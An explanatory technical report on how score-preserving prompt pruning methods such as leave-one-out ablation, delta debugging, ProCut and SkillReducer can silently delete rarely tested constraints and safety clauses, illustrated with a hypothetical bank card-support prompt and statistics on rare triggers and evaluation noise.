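# How score-preserving prompt pruning deletes rarely tested constraints and safety clauses

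## Instructions made of clauses, and why people shorten them

Score-preserving pruning shortens the written instructions given to a large language model. An engineer or a program deletes a piece of the text, runs the model again on a fixed set of test inputs, and keeps the deletion if the score does not drop. The method works well on text that has no effect. It can also remove a sentence that matters a great deal, but only in rare cases, or one whose effect the test does not measure. In both cases the score stays the same, so nobody has a reason to check what was lost. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Few researchers have measured it directly, and some of those who did found little harm.

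### System prompts, templates and skill files

A language model produces text by continuing the text it is given, which engineers call its context. They measure the length of text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and companies that sell access to models charge by the token.

A system prompt is text that a company or developer places at the start of the context, before the user's first message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses one in every conversation in its own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company revises this prompt periodically and uses it to supply current information, such as which models exist, and to encourage certain behaviour. The prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), for instance, opens with a passage about the company's products, for use if the person asks. Developers who build products on a model write their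 own system prompts, which can be very short. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives a one-sentence example that assigns the model the role of a coding assistant specializing in Python.

A prompt template is a prompt with gaps in it. Anthropic's *Prompting tools* gives the example of a translation service. The fixed part is an instruction to translate a text from English to Spanish, and a placeholder in double brackets marks where each customer's text goes. In a larger product, the gaps might hold a customer's question, a document found by a search, or an account's history. The product sends the fixed part to the model with every request.

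The third kind of text is written for agents, language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a file system or a web browser. An agent skill is a folder of instructions for one sort of task, and its main file is always called SKILL.md. Anthropic devised the format and later released it as an open standard. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. The standard's site, Agent Skills, describes three stages of loading. At startup the agent loads only the name and a short description of each skill. When a request matches a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md into its context. It opens other files in the folder only if the task needs them, so a skill for PDF documents can keep its advice on filling in forms in a separate file.

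The differences between the three hardly matter for pruning. Each is ordinary prose that a model receives repeatedly, and anyone with access to the file can delete a sentence from it.

### Clauses, scoring sets and ablation

In this report, a clause is the smallest piece of an instruction that states one requirement and can be removed on its own. It need not match a sentence or a paragraph. *ProCut* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a LinkedIn paper on shortening prompts, gives a sample prompt about climate policy that can be split in two ways. Splitting it by sentence produces eleven units, including a 300-word limit and a request for APA citations. When a language model splits it by meaning, it has four units: a role, a task, a format and an input. Deleting the format unit also deletes every requirement inside it, including any that the test inputs never exercise.

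A scoring set is a collection of inputs and a grading rule for comparing candidate prompts. The rule may be an exact match with a reference answer, a program that runs the output as code, or a second language model that acts as judge. The score is normally the average over all the inputs. Ablation means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. For a prompt, this means deleting one or more clauses and running the scoring set again.

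Score-preserving pruning uses ablation to decide what to delete. It deletes a piece of text whenever removing it keeps the score on the scoring set within a tolerance the engineer chooses. An engineer might accept no loss, or a loss of one point in exchange for a prompt half as long.

### How instructions grow

Instructions get longer because the easiest way to fix an assistant's mistake is to add a line against it, and the line stays. Anthropic encourages something similar by advising skill authors to have Claude record its successful approaches and common mistakes in the skill as they work. Skills are much longer than the format's designers seem to have expected. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* puts a full SKILL.md at about 500 tokens, but *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a mean of 2,796 tokens across 55,315 skills from public code repositories. A hundred skills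 from a curated marketplace averaged 5,922 tokens.

Software that writes prompts adds text faster than people do. TextGrad repeatedly revises a prompt to improve it, guided by a language model's written criticism of the outputs. Xu and colleagues report that it adds roughly 500 tokens per iteration. In one run, a one-sentence prompt for extractive question answering (copying the answer to a question out of a passage) grew to 2,272 tokens in three iterations, more than that average implies.

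The finished prompt bans stray spaces inside the answer tags in four places: the output requirements, the formatting section, a closing checklist and the examples of wrong answers. One of its rules is to leave out a person's rank unless the question requires it, yet one of its model answers is "General Creighton Abrams". Nobody would write a prompt like this by hand, and a fair amount of it could be cut without loss.

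Skills that agents revise themselves grow in a similar way. *SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tracked skills that an automatic procedure edits after each round of feedback on the agent's attempts. By the fifth round, the skills averaged about 5.2 times their original length, with 5.6 times for web search, 3.1 for research-level mathematics and 6.7 for spreadsheet work. In a separate run of sixteen rounds on the mathematics tasks, with three different models, the skills ended at only 2.5 to 3.7 times their original length, so the fivefold average does not apply to every task.

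Bai and colleagues attribute the growth of skills to the habit of appending. People add each fix for a failure as new text, even when an older passage already contains the same rule, so the skill keeps growing after new requirements have become less frequent. Bai and colleagues also note that even a warning that appears only once in such a skill may have been added after a serious failure, which matters for any plan to shorten it.

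Gao and colleagues drew 90 skills from their three sources, split them into 15,107 paragraph-sized items, and had a language model sort the items by type. Core rules, meaning instructions the agent can act on, made up 38.5%. Background explanation made up 40.7% and examples 12.9%, and nearly all the rest was boilerplate for copying.

The figure is a share of items, and the share of tokens could differ if rules are shorter or longer than explanations. An item that isn't labelled "core rule" may still be needed. When Gao and colleagues looked at the skills that got worse after shortening, the recurring cause was an example that had also served as a specification, because the skill's author had shown the expected behaviour but never stated it.

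### The case for cutting

The most obvious reason to shorten prompts is to save money. At the prices Gao and colleagues quote, a 10,000-token skill costs between $0.03 and $0.15 each time an agent loads it, and a team that uses agents heavily can spend hundreds of dollars a month on skill text alone. Xu and colleagues shortened two prompts in live use at LinkedIn. The first, which sorted recruiters' actions by intent, lost 73% of its tokens with no fall in accuracy. The second, which judged candidates' qualifications, went from more than 2,200 tokens to about 300, a cut of 84%, and performed slightly better. They estimate the savings at about $7,000 and $8,000 per million calls. They tested the second prompt on 46 labelled examples, which is enough to show that the shorter version handles ordinary candidates but too few to show much about unusual ones.

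A long prompt also delays the reply, because the model has to process the whole prompt before it can begin. It can be hard to maintain too, because overlapping or conflicting sections make it hard to audit, and the team that inherits it may not know which of two contradictory lines works.

Another argument for shortening prompts is that surplus text makes the model perform worse. Xu and colleagues describe this as dilution, where the model can lose track of important instructions in a very long prompt. If so, pruning surplus text helps the model follow the important rules, and someone who never deletes a safety clause may end up with a prompt so long that the model follows none of its clauses reliably.

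The best-known result in favor of shortening skills comes from *SkillReducer*, a system that condenses a skill's rules and moves much of the remaining material into files the agent can open on demand. Gao and colleagues tested 600 skills on five tasks each. The shortened skills scored 0.742 on average against 0.722 for the originals, a relative gain of 2.8%. The same agent scored 0.684 with no skill loaded, so shortening a skill added about half as much as loading the original did.

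Of the 600 skills behind that average, 25.3% improved, 14.0% got worse and the rest did not change. Gao and colleagues attribute half of the losses to skills that the agent no longer needed and some of the others to noise in the evaluation, which leaves 4.7% of all skills with real damage from compression. The gain also calls for some caution, because the system used the evaluation tasks to decide which removed material to restore, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The agent could also still reach much of what the system took out of the main file.

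Results for outright deletion are more mixed. Xu and colleagues tested a prompt template on twelve benchmark tasks and found that two of its standard parts, a role ("You are an expert in...") and a request to think step by step, contributed almost nothing. Keeping half of the template's parts raised the mean score of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, from 0.817 to about 0.84 under five of their six methods for choosing the parts. The score of the larger GPT-4.1 fell from 0.886 to about 0.87. Both changes are small, so the safer reading is that half of such a template adds almost nothing, and that whether removing it helps depends on the model.

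Newer models strengthen the case for shortening prompts, because some instructions exist only to correct the faults of older models. When version 2.0 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came out in September 2025 along with a new model, its system prompt went from 188 lines to 169. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), a blogger's comparison of the two versions, suggests that the new model had made some of the old "hot-fix" instructions unnecessary. Anthropic announced a much larger cut in July 2026. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the prompt for the more advanced models.

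Anthropic saw no loss on its coding evaluations after shortening Claude Code's system prompt. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic's technical staff says the newest models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. Anthropic now relies less on flat prohibitions and more on giving the model context. Most of the old text had probably stopped helping with coding, but an unchanged coding score is weaker evidence that sentences serving another purpose were unnecessary.

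### A bank's card-support assistant

Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers' questions about their cards. The model's system prompt has five clauses, and the bank wants to shorten it.

Two quantities describe how much each clause affects the model's behavior. The trigger rate, *p*, is the share of real inputs to which the clause applies. The removal effect, *d*, is how much removing the clause raises the failure rate on those inputs. A clause can have a high *p* and a low *d* if it applies all the time but the model would mostly do what it requires anyway. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

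| Clause | Tokens | Trigger rate *p* | Removal effect *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Answer only from the supplied policy text | 12 | 100% | 15% |
| (B) Return one JSON object | 20 | 100% | 60% |
| (C) Write yen amounts without decimals | 10 | 2% | 50% |
| (D) Never repeat a full card number | 15 | 0.5% | 40% |
| (E) If the customer is being coerced into a transfer, stop and hand over to the fraud team | 40 | 0.1% | 80% |

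Clauses A and B apply to every question. A keeps the assistant from inventing policy, and its removal effect is modest because a model given the policy text usually uses it anyway. B requires JSON, a structured text format, because the program that displays the answer on the customer's screen cannot read anything else.

The remaining clauses apply only in particular situations. C matters when a customer has a payment in Japan, where amounts have no decimal places. D matters when a customer types a card number into the chat, because a reply that repeats it leaves the number in one more record. E applies when a customer writes in while a fraudster on the phone is telling them what to do. Its removal effect is high because a model without the clause would tend to answer the question as asked and help the transfer go through. E is also the longest clause in the prompt and the one the fewest customers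 trigger.

The bank's scoring set has 200 past customer questions, each with a reference answer. The grader checks replies against those answers on the points that A, C, D and E cover. It ignores format, so a reply in plain prose with the right content gets full marks.

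## How pruning by ablation decides what to delete

With five clauses and 200 graded questions, the bank can start pruning. The loop is short:

```
P = the full prompt, split into clauses
repeat:
    choose a piece of P
    score P without that piece on the scoring set
    if the acceptance rule allows it, delete the piece from P
until no remaining deletion is acceptable
```

Nothing in the loop depends on what a clause says. Only the score decides whether a deletion stands.

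How the prompt is split limits what the loop can do. ProCut, the LinkedIn pruning tool from Xu and colleagues, can split by sentence or by meaning, or use blocks that the prompt's owners have marked. CUTIA, an open-source Python library, splits the prompt recursively and tries to cut each chunk. If the cut lowers quality too much, it tries rewriting the chunk, and it keeps the original only if both fail.

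Programs were deleting text from prompts before prompts grew as long as they are today. *GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) searched for better instructions by making random edits to ones written for people. The program split an instruction into phrases, then deleted a phrase, swapped two, paraphrased one, or restored one it had deleted earlier. It tried five edited versions per round for up to ten rounds and scored each version on 100 examples.

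GrIPS raised average accuracy on eight classification tasks by 2.4 to 9.4 points, depending on the model. When Prasad and colleagues disabled one type of edit at a time on GPT-2 XL, a small early model, accuracy fell most without deletion, by 2.56 points. Some of the instructions GrIPS selected were incoherent to a human reader. *RPS* (2026) uses GrIPS as a baseline, letting it delete random sentences from a prompt that sets out a lawyer's policy.

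### Scoring each clause

Write *S*(*T*) for the average score of a prompt containing the set of clauses *T*, and *P* for the full set of *M* clauses. Leave-one-out removes each clause in turn and records how far the score drops:

$$a_i = S(P) - S(P \setminus \{i\})$$

Suppose the bank's 200 questions include four about yen payments, one from a customer who typed in a card number, and none from a customer under coercion. Removing A, the clause about using only the supplied policy, causes 30 more wrong answers and lowers the score by 15 points. Removing C, the yen clause, causes two more wrong answers and lowers it by 1 point. Removing B, the JSON clause, doesn't change the score because the grader ignores format. Removing D, the card-number clause, doesn't change it either if the model happens not to repeat that one card number. Removing E, the coercion clause, has no effect on the score because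 no question tests it.

Greedy backward elimination runs leave-one-out again after every deletion. Each round tries every remaining single deletion and makes the one that leaves the score highest. The procedure stops when even the best deletion breaks the acceptance rule. This helps when two clauses have the same effect. Leave-one-out measures zero effect for both, so an engineer who deletes every clause with zero measured effect loses both. Backward elimination deletes one, and the other's effect shows up in the next round. ProCut offers the reverse procedure, forward selection, which starts with an empty prompt and repeatedly adds the segment that raises the score most.

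Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a prompt, a clause's value is its average contribution over every order in which someone could add the clauses one at a time:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[S(T \cup \{i\}) - S(T)\bigr]$$

An exact answer requires a score for every possible combination of clauses, so programs usually estimate it from a random sample of combinations.

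LASSO, a form of linear regression, also starts from random combinations. The program scores *K* prompts, each with a random selection of clauses, and fits a weight β to each clause:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(S_k - \beta_0 - \sum_{i} \beta_i z_{ki}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |\beta_i|$$

Here *z* is 1 if prompt *k* contains clause *i* and 0 otherwise. The last term penalises weights and pushes small ones to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of clauses that matter. A clause with a one-point effect, like C, can easily get a weight of zero.

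The methods that take more compute measure interactions between clauses better, but they don't help with a clause that no test input triggers. If the scoring set contains no coerced customer, adding E leaves the score unchanged whatever else the prompt contains, so every difference in E's Shapley sum is zero and nothing in the scores leads LASSO to give it weight. In practice, an extra sentence may change a few answers to ordinary questions, but those changes don't show how the assistant treats a coerced customer.

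### Delta debugging and what "1-minimal" means

Delta debugging saves tests by removing clauses in blocks. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, used it to shrink inputs that crash a program. In one case the Mozilla browser crashed on 896 lines of HTML, and the algorithm reduced them to the single line responsible. The standard version is ddmin, and *WDD* (2024) sets out its steps. For a prompt, "passes" means that the shortened text still meets the acceptance rule:

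```
start with n = 2
split the clauses into n parts of similar size
if one part passes on its own:      keep only that part, set n = 2, repeat
else if the rest passes without
     one of the parts:              drop that part, lower n by 1 (minimum 2), repeat
else if parts can still be split:   double n (up to one clause per part), repeat
else:                               stop
```

Suppose the bank runs ddmin with the rule that the score must not fall. Neither half of the prompt passes alone, so the program splits the prompt into A, B, C, and the pair D and E. The prompt passes without B, so the program deletes B. It also passes without D and E, so the program deletes both at once, without testing the removal of either one alone. It stops with A and C left.

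Zeller calls this result 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining clause would make the prompt fail. ddmin guarantees this by trying every remaining single deletion before it stops. The result may not be the shortest prompt that would pass, since the prompt might still pass if two clauses were removed together.

If the test is monotone, meaning that adding clauses to a passing prompt never makes it fail, no smaller subset of ddmin's result can pass. If one did, the result minus a single clause would also pass, and ddmin has already ruled that out. Even then, a shorter prompt made from a different selection of clauses might also pass.

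*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) warns that monotonicity may fail in practice for ordinary software. Gao and colleagues, whose SkillReducer uses ddmin, concede that monotonicity is a worse assumption for prompts because surplus text can distract the model. Language models may also answer the same question differently on two runs, so even the basic guarantee depends on the score being repeatable.

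The larger limitation is that 1-minimality describes the clauses that remain. It shows nothing about the deleted clauses except that the prompt passed this particular test without them. The bank's two-clause prompt is 1-minimal even though it has no rule for a customer under coercion.

The methods differ greatly in how many scorings they need. In the table, a scoring is one pass through the whole scoring set, which takes 200 model calls for the bank. The limits for ddmin come from *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, and the figures for 40 clauses follow by arithmetic.

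| Method | Scorings for *M* clauses | For 40 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | *M* + 1 | 41 |
| Greedy backward elimination | up to *M*(*M* + 1)/2 + 1 | up to 821 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2 to the power *M* | about 1.1 trillion |
| Shapley values from *K* random orders | about *K* × *M* | about 4,000 if *K* = 100 |
| LASSO on *K* random combinations | *K* | 200 if *K* = 200 |
| ddmin | about log₂ *M* at best, *M*² + 3*M* at worst | about 5 to 1,720 |

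Leave-one-out ablation of a 40-clause prompt on 200 test inputs takes 8,200 model calls, and sampled Shapley values take perhaps a hundred times as many. Every input added to the scoring set increases the cost, which tempts people to keep the set small.

### Acceptance rules

Once the program has a score for a shortened prompt, it needs a rule for whether to accept it. The choice of rule changes what the bank loses, even with identical measurements:

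| Rule | What the bank deletes |
|---|---|
| The score must rise | Nothing |
| The score must not fall | B, D and E |
| The score must stay within 1 point of the original | B, C, D and E |
| Keep the top 40% of clauses | B, D and E |
| Add 0.05 points for each token saved | E first, then B and D |

GrIPS and SAPO, a prompt optimizer described in *From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026), both require the score to rise. This is the strictest rule because it rejects any deletion that leaves the score unchanged, which also makes it a poor way to shorten a prompt. The rule can still let a needed clause go, because an optimizer that rewrites whole passages may improve one instruction and drop another in the same edit, and the new version passes if the total score rises. When two candidates tie, SAPO takes the one with the smaller edit, which makes such losses less likely.

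A tolerance needs a fixed reference point. If the program compares each new prompt with the last one it accepted, ten deletions that each lower the score by 0.9 points can all pass under a one-point tolerance, for a total loss of nine points. Comparing every candidate with the original prompt prevents this.

ProCut keeps a fixed fraction of the segments, choosing those with the highest measured contribution. The user sets the fraction to meet a cost target or tunes it for performance. This quota can force the deletion of text that the task plainly needs. It can also leave the choice to chance. If the bank keeps four of its five clauses, it has to delete B, D or E, and a ranking in which all three score zero gives no basis for choosing among them.

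When deleting a clause leaves the test score unchanged, a reward for shorter prompts favors deleting it. At 0.05 points per token, removing the 40-token coercion clause raises the bank's total by two points, more than any other deletion in the prompt. Removing C gains half a point for length but loses a whole point on the tests, so C stays.

### ProCut's benchmarks and live prompts

Xu and colleagues tested ProCut on twelve tasks from five public benchmarks, covering arithmetic, reading comprehension, programming and general reasoning. Each task had 20 training and 100 test examples, except college mathematics, which had 75 test examples. Their template had five possible parts: a role, a request to think step by step, worked examples, a passage to read and the question itself. No task used more than four.

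On GPT-4.1 mini, the four standard attribution methods averaged between 0.748 and 0.752 across three levels of compression, against 0.817 for the full template. Keeping three quarters or half of the parts scored slightly higher than the full template, but keeping a quarter scored only about 0.57.

At that level, only one of the four parts is kept. In the reading task, the question ranked highest, so the passage containing the answer was deleted and the score fell from 0.729 to about 0.24. A search over all combinations averaged 0.749, slightly below two of the methods that approximate it, so differences of a few thousandths are probably noise.

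ProCut did far better than random deletion (average 0.343) and better than asking a language model to shorten the prompt (average 0.462). Much of this advantage comes from keeping the question in the prompt. On the larger GPT-4.1, with three quarters of the parts kept, asking a model to shorten the prompt scored 0.871, and the four attribution methods scored 0.872 to 0.878.

ProCut can also have a language model propose a few combinations of segments to test and then rank the segments from the results. This takes fewer scorings than leave-one-out and cut the running time by 52%. It averaged 0.744 with two combinations, close to the standard methods, but only 0.706 with four.

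The template had no separate part that applied only to unusual inputs, so the benchmarks could not show whether ProCut would delete such a part. The two LinkedIn prompts, which ProCut cut by 73% and 84%, are more relevant. But the second prompt was checked on 46 examples, where each candidate accounts for about 2.2 percentage points, so ProCut could easily have deleted a rule that changes the verdict for one candidate in a hundred without affecting the result.

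Two prompts in the paper's appendix come closer to showing what pruning can remove. Xu and colleagues ran TextGrad, the program that wrote the 2,272-token reading prompt, both alone and with ProCut pruning after each round. The prompt written without pruning includes an instruction to return an empty pair of answer tags if the model finds no valid answer. The pruned prompt, at 896 tokens, includes a rule against guessing but no instruction for what to return instead.

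The pruned prompt still scored higher, 0.820 against 0.803. The test used the 2016 SQuAD benchmark, which contains only questions that the passage answers, so an instruction for unanswerable ones could not have raised the score, and no one could have told from the score that it was missing. The two prompts come from separate runs, so TextGrad may never have written the rule in the second one.

The paper's limitations section says that ProCut assumes a reliable metric, that ranking by a language model is a heuristic, and that the benchmarks may overlap with the models' training data. It doesn't discuss requirements that few inputs trigger, and neither the method nor the appendices list segments the program must keep. Xu and colleagues did test the effect of unreliable grading. Adding moderate random noise to the scores changed the results by at most 1%, and replacing the reference answers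 in an arithmetic task with a language model's judgement made almost no difference. These tests are useful checks on grading errors, but they don't address inputs that were never in the set.

### SkillReducer's simulated and real tests

SkillReducer treats the two parts of a skill differently. It uses ddmin on the short description that tells an agent when to open the skill. A language model splits the description into clauses, and a shortened version passes only if another model still picks the right skill for every request in a simulated test. To make the choice harder, the test adds four existing skills with similar wording and one invented to be easily confused with the target. For example, a skill about JWT authentication might be tested against an invented one about refreshing OAuth tokens.

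Gao and colleagues expected this test to be too lenient, so they also tried the descriptions in Claude Code. If a request that used to open the skill no longer did, the program restored the deleted clause that helped most. It repeated this step up to three times before going back to the original description. Of 600 skills, 252 passed without any restored text, 245 passed after the program restored some text, and 39 went back to their original descriptions. The other 64 had not opened even with their original descriptions.

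For the 536 skills that originally worked, 53% of the shortened descriptions failed their first test in the real system. This is some of the best evidence that a stand-in test can approve harmful deletions, although the deletions here broke ordinary requests and involved no rare clause. Gao and colleagues can report that all 536 still worked at the end because the restoration step replaced any description that kept failing with the original, which had already passed on the same requests.

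SkillReducer's headline 48% reduction in description length includes 429 skills whose descriptions were missing or very short. For these, SkillReducer wrote a new description and then measured how much it could shorten its own text. Existing descriptions shrank by 56.5% on average and the newly written ones by 44.6%.

SkillReducer uses a language model, not ddmin, to prune the main body of a skill. The model labels each paragraph as a core rule, background, example, template or repetition. SkillReducer then keeps the core rules in the main file, deletes the repetition, and moves the rest to the on-demand files. If the labelling fails three times, the paragraph counts as a core rule. On average this removed 39% of the body's tokens.

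The shortened version then goes through two checks. In the first, a language model compares it with the original and looks for missing instructions. This check needs no test inputs, so a clause about a rare emergency gets the same attention as one that applies every day. When Gao and colleagues compressed 198 skills from public repositories using only this check, 25.3% failed it. For each type of content that fails, the program goes back to the original text.

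An instruction can still pass this check if it has moved to another file. The agent opened such files about 30% of the time, so it might not see a safety rule mislabelled as background when the rule applies. SkillReducer adds a note to each file about when to use it, which should help if the agent recognises the situation.

For the second check, the program generates five tasks for each skill and compares how well the agent does them with the original and shortened versions. If the agent does worse with the shortened version, the program moves the relevant examples or background back into the main file in their original wording and tries again, at most twice. With this process, 86.0% of skills passed and the other 14.0% got worse.

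The correction loop ran on 38 skills, although 84 finished with a lower score than the original, which is hard to reconcile with the description of how the loop works. The main text reports that 31 of the 38 recovered, but an appendix reports 27.

Gao and colleagues also tested their compressed skills on SkillsBench, an independent set of 87 tasks with automatic grading. All 87 passed with both the original and the compressed skills. But 86 also passed with no skill, so the benchmark could hardly have detected a lost instruction.

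The paper's appendix acknowledges that the generated tasks may not cover a failure that appears in real use, and compares this to the incompleteness of software testing. A shortened skill can also do worse in practice when the correction loop fails, because the program then keeps the best version it has found. The appendix therefore overstates its case when it calls gaps in the tasks the only way this can happen.

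### Scoring clauses only on mistakes

Some optimizers look for the parts of a prompt that cause errors, and measure each part only on inputs the model got wrong. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, do this in a method called Hierarchical Attribution Prompt Optimization, or HAPO. Let *E* be the inputs the model got wrong, and let the loss *L* be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Leaving out the smoothing across rounds, a unit *u* of the prompt *P* gets this score:

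$$s(u) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x \in E}\bigl[L(P \setminus u,\, x) - L(P,\, x)\bigr]$$

Every input in *E* already has a loss of 1 with the full prompt. Removing a unit changes the loss by −1 if it fixes the answer and by 0 if the answer stays wrong, so no unit can score above zero.

A clause that already works therefore gets no credit. In the bank's case, clause A prevents 30 wrong answers, so those questions aren't in *E*. A scores zero at best, the same as a sentence that does nothing. HAPO then selects the four highest-scoring units for editing, and deletion is one of the five possible edits. The full formula also includes the gains from earlier edits, so a working clause won't always reach the top four.

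HAPO has some protection against the damage this could cause. It scores each edit by the change in accuracy on a separate set of examples, and stops if more than 10% of previously correct items start to fail. If the bank used HAPO, those checks would probably detect the loss of A, but they would miss the loss of E unless the examples included a coerced customer. Chen and colleagues used only 3% of each benchmark task during optimization.

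SAPO uses successes as well as failures. Kulin and colleagues show a language model the five best and five worst results from 150 training examples and have it name the strong and weak segments of the prompt. The next version should keep the strong segments and mostly change the weak ones. Working instructions are therefore more likely to survive, provided that their effect appears in those ten examples. SAPO divides every prompt into four segments, for role, context, tasks and output format, so a rarely tested clause is kept or changed along with the segment that contains it.

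## Rare triggers, noise and the reward for brevity

The bank's 200 test questions contained nobody under coercion, which is what one should expect from a set that size. Suppose the bank draws its questions at random from real traffic. Each question has a probability of 1 − *p* of not triggering a given clause, so the chance that none of *n* questions triggers it is

$$P(\text{no trigger}) = (1-p)^n$$

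This is 0.999 to the power 200, or 82%, for E, the coercion clause. It is 37% for D, the card-number clause, and 2% for C, the yen clause.

A bank of *n* questions has a 95% chance of containing at least one trigger when (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* has to be about 3/*p*. D therefore needs about 600 questions and E about 3,000. With 3,000 questions, leave-one-out on the five-clause prompt would take 18,000 model calls, up from 1,200.

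By the same arithmetic, if 200 random questions include no coerced customer, the bank can be 95% confident only that such customers make up less than 1.5% (3/200) of its traffic. The true rate in the example is 0.1%. So an engineer who has never seen a clause triggered in testing has little idea how rare its trigger is.

Real scoring sets can be much smaller. Xu and colleagues had 46 examples for their second LinkedIn prompt, and a set of that size has a 63% chance of missing a clause that applies to 1% of inputs. A long prompt may also have many such clauses. If 40 clauses each apply to 0.5% of inputs, a random set of 200 will miss about 15 of them on average.

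A single trigger may not be enough either. D has a removal effect of 40%, so one customer typing in a card number will reveal no difference 60% of the time, as happened to the bank. Replacing *p* with *p* × *d* in the formula gives the chance of seeing no extra failure, which is 67% for D. The bank would need about 1,500 questions for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If several come from the same conversation, the set has fewer separate chances to include a rare case than its size suggests. Choosing typical questions makes rare cases even less likely to appear. The formula no longer applies if an engineer deliberately writes questions for rare clauses.

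### Effects smaller than the noise

C almost always gets tested, but it can still lose its place. Removing it raises the failure rate by 50% on 2% of inputs, so the expected drop in the score is *p* × *d*, or 1 point. The bank has to detect that drop in a score that varies with the choice of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured accuracy *a* and the accuracy the model would have over all possible questions:

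$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 85% on 200 questions has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the bank tested the two prompts on separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points, more than three times the effect of C.

These figures may be optimistic. Miller found that on DROP, a reading benchmark that asks many questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for questions sharing a passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

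The bank can do better by running both prompts on the same questions and comparing the results question by question. Miller recommends this paired comparison because questions that are hard for one version are usually hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write the paired error in terms of *q*, the share of questions whose result changes, and Δ, the true difference in accuracy:

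$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

If removing C changes only two of the 200 answers, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. But editing a prompt usually changes unrelated answers too. In Hu and Tang's experiments, *q* − Δ² ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2, which would mean a standard error of 1.2 to 3.2 points on the bank's set. Their edits rewrote whole instructions. Deleting one sentence probably changes fewer answers, so the low end of that range is the better guess.

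The bank can also ask each question several times and average the results. This reduces the noise from the model answering differently on different runs, but it doesn't add new kinds of question. On a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at 4 points for a model with 50% accuracy, and at 1 to 2 points for a comparison that uses both pairing and averaging.

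Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a drop of a given size δ. Detecting it 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, takes roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,v}{\delta^2}$$

where *v* is the variance of the question-by-question differences. In his example, *v* is 1/9 and a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. The last column below uses the more favorable 0.03 from the low end of Hu and Tang's range.

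| Clause | Expected drop | Chance that 200 questions never trigger it | Questions for a 95% chance of one trigger | Questions to detect the drop in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (yen) | 1 point | 2% | 150 | 2,400 |
| D (card number) | 0.2 points | 37% | 600 | 59,000 |
| E (coercion) | 0.08 points | 82% | 3,000 | 370,000 |

The average failure rate is a very inefficient way to detect these effects. Removing E raises the failure rate among coerced customers by 80 points, which a handful of test cases would show. But those customers ask 0.1% of the questions, so the average rises by only 0.08 points.

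More practically, pairing lets an engineer read the answers that changed. If removing C turns two correct answers wrong, and both involve yen, the explanation is obvious. A significance test based only on the counts would miss it. If each change were equally likely to be for better or worse, two changes would both be for the worse a quarter of the time. It takes five changes, all for the worse, to bring that probability below 5%.

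### What an unchanged score can show

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts for checking whether a source supports a claim. Both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores differed by 8.34 points on 120 new examples, so the tie did not show that the prompts were interchangeable.

Medical researchers have often made this mistake. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two treatments were equally good. A result that isn't significant may only mean that the trial was too small, as Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the claim rested on a test that had merely failed to find a difference.

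Medical researchers address this with a non-inferiority test. They choose a margin, the largest acceptable loss, then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the new treatment and the old. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, focus on the lower end of that interval, and the new treatment passes if it lies above minus the margin. A small, noisy trial has a wide interval and tends to fail, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to make the change.

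Suppose the bank sets a margin of 1 point, deletes a sentence and gets exactly the same score. With a paired standard error of 1.2 points, the interval runs from −2.4 to +2.4, so the deletion fails because the interval includes losses of more than 1 point. It would have passed under the rule "the score must not fall". The bank would need about 1,150 questions for a deletion with no measured difference to pass.

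This better protects clauses like C, but it won't stop E from being deleted. Removing E lowers the average by 0.08 points, which is well within the margin the bank allows, and a large, accurate test would correctly show this.

Schumi and Wittes also warn that a trial can pass because it can't detect a difference. They imagine a trial so badly randomized that half the patients in each group get the new drug and half get the old. The groups then do equally well, so the new drug looks non-inferior whatever its effects. Similarly, a scoring set with no coerced customers can't detect a difference between prompts with and without E.

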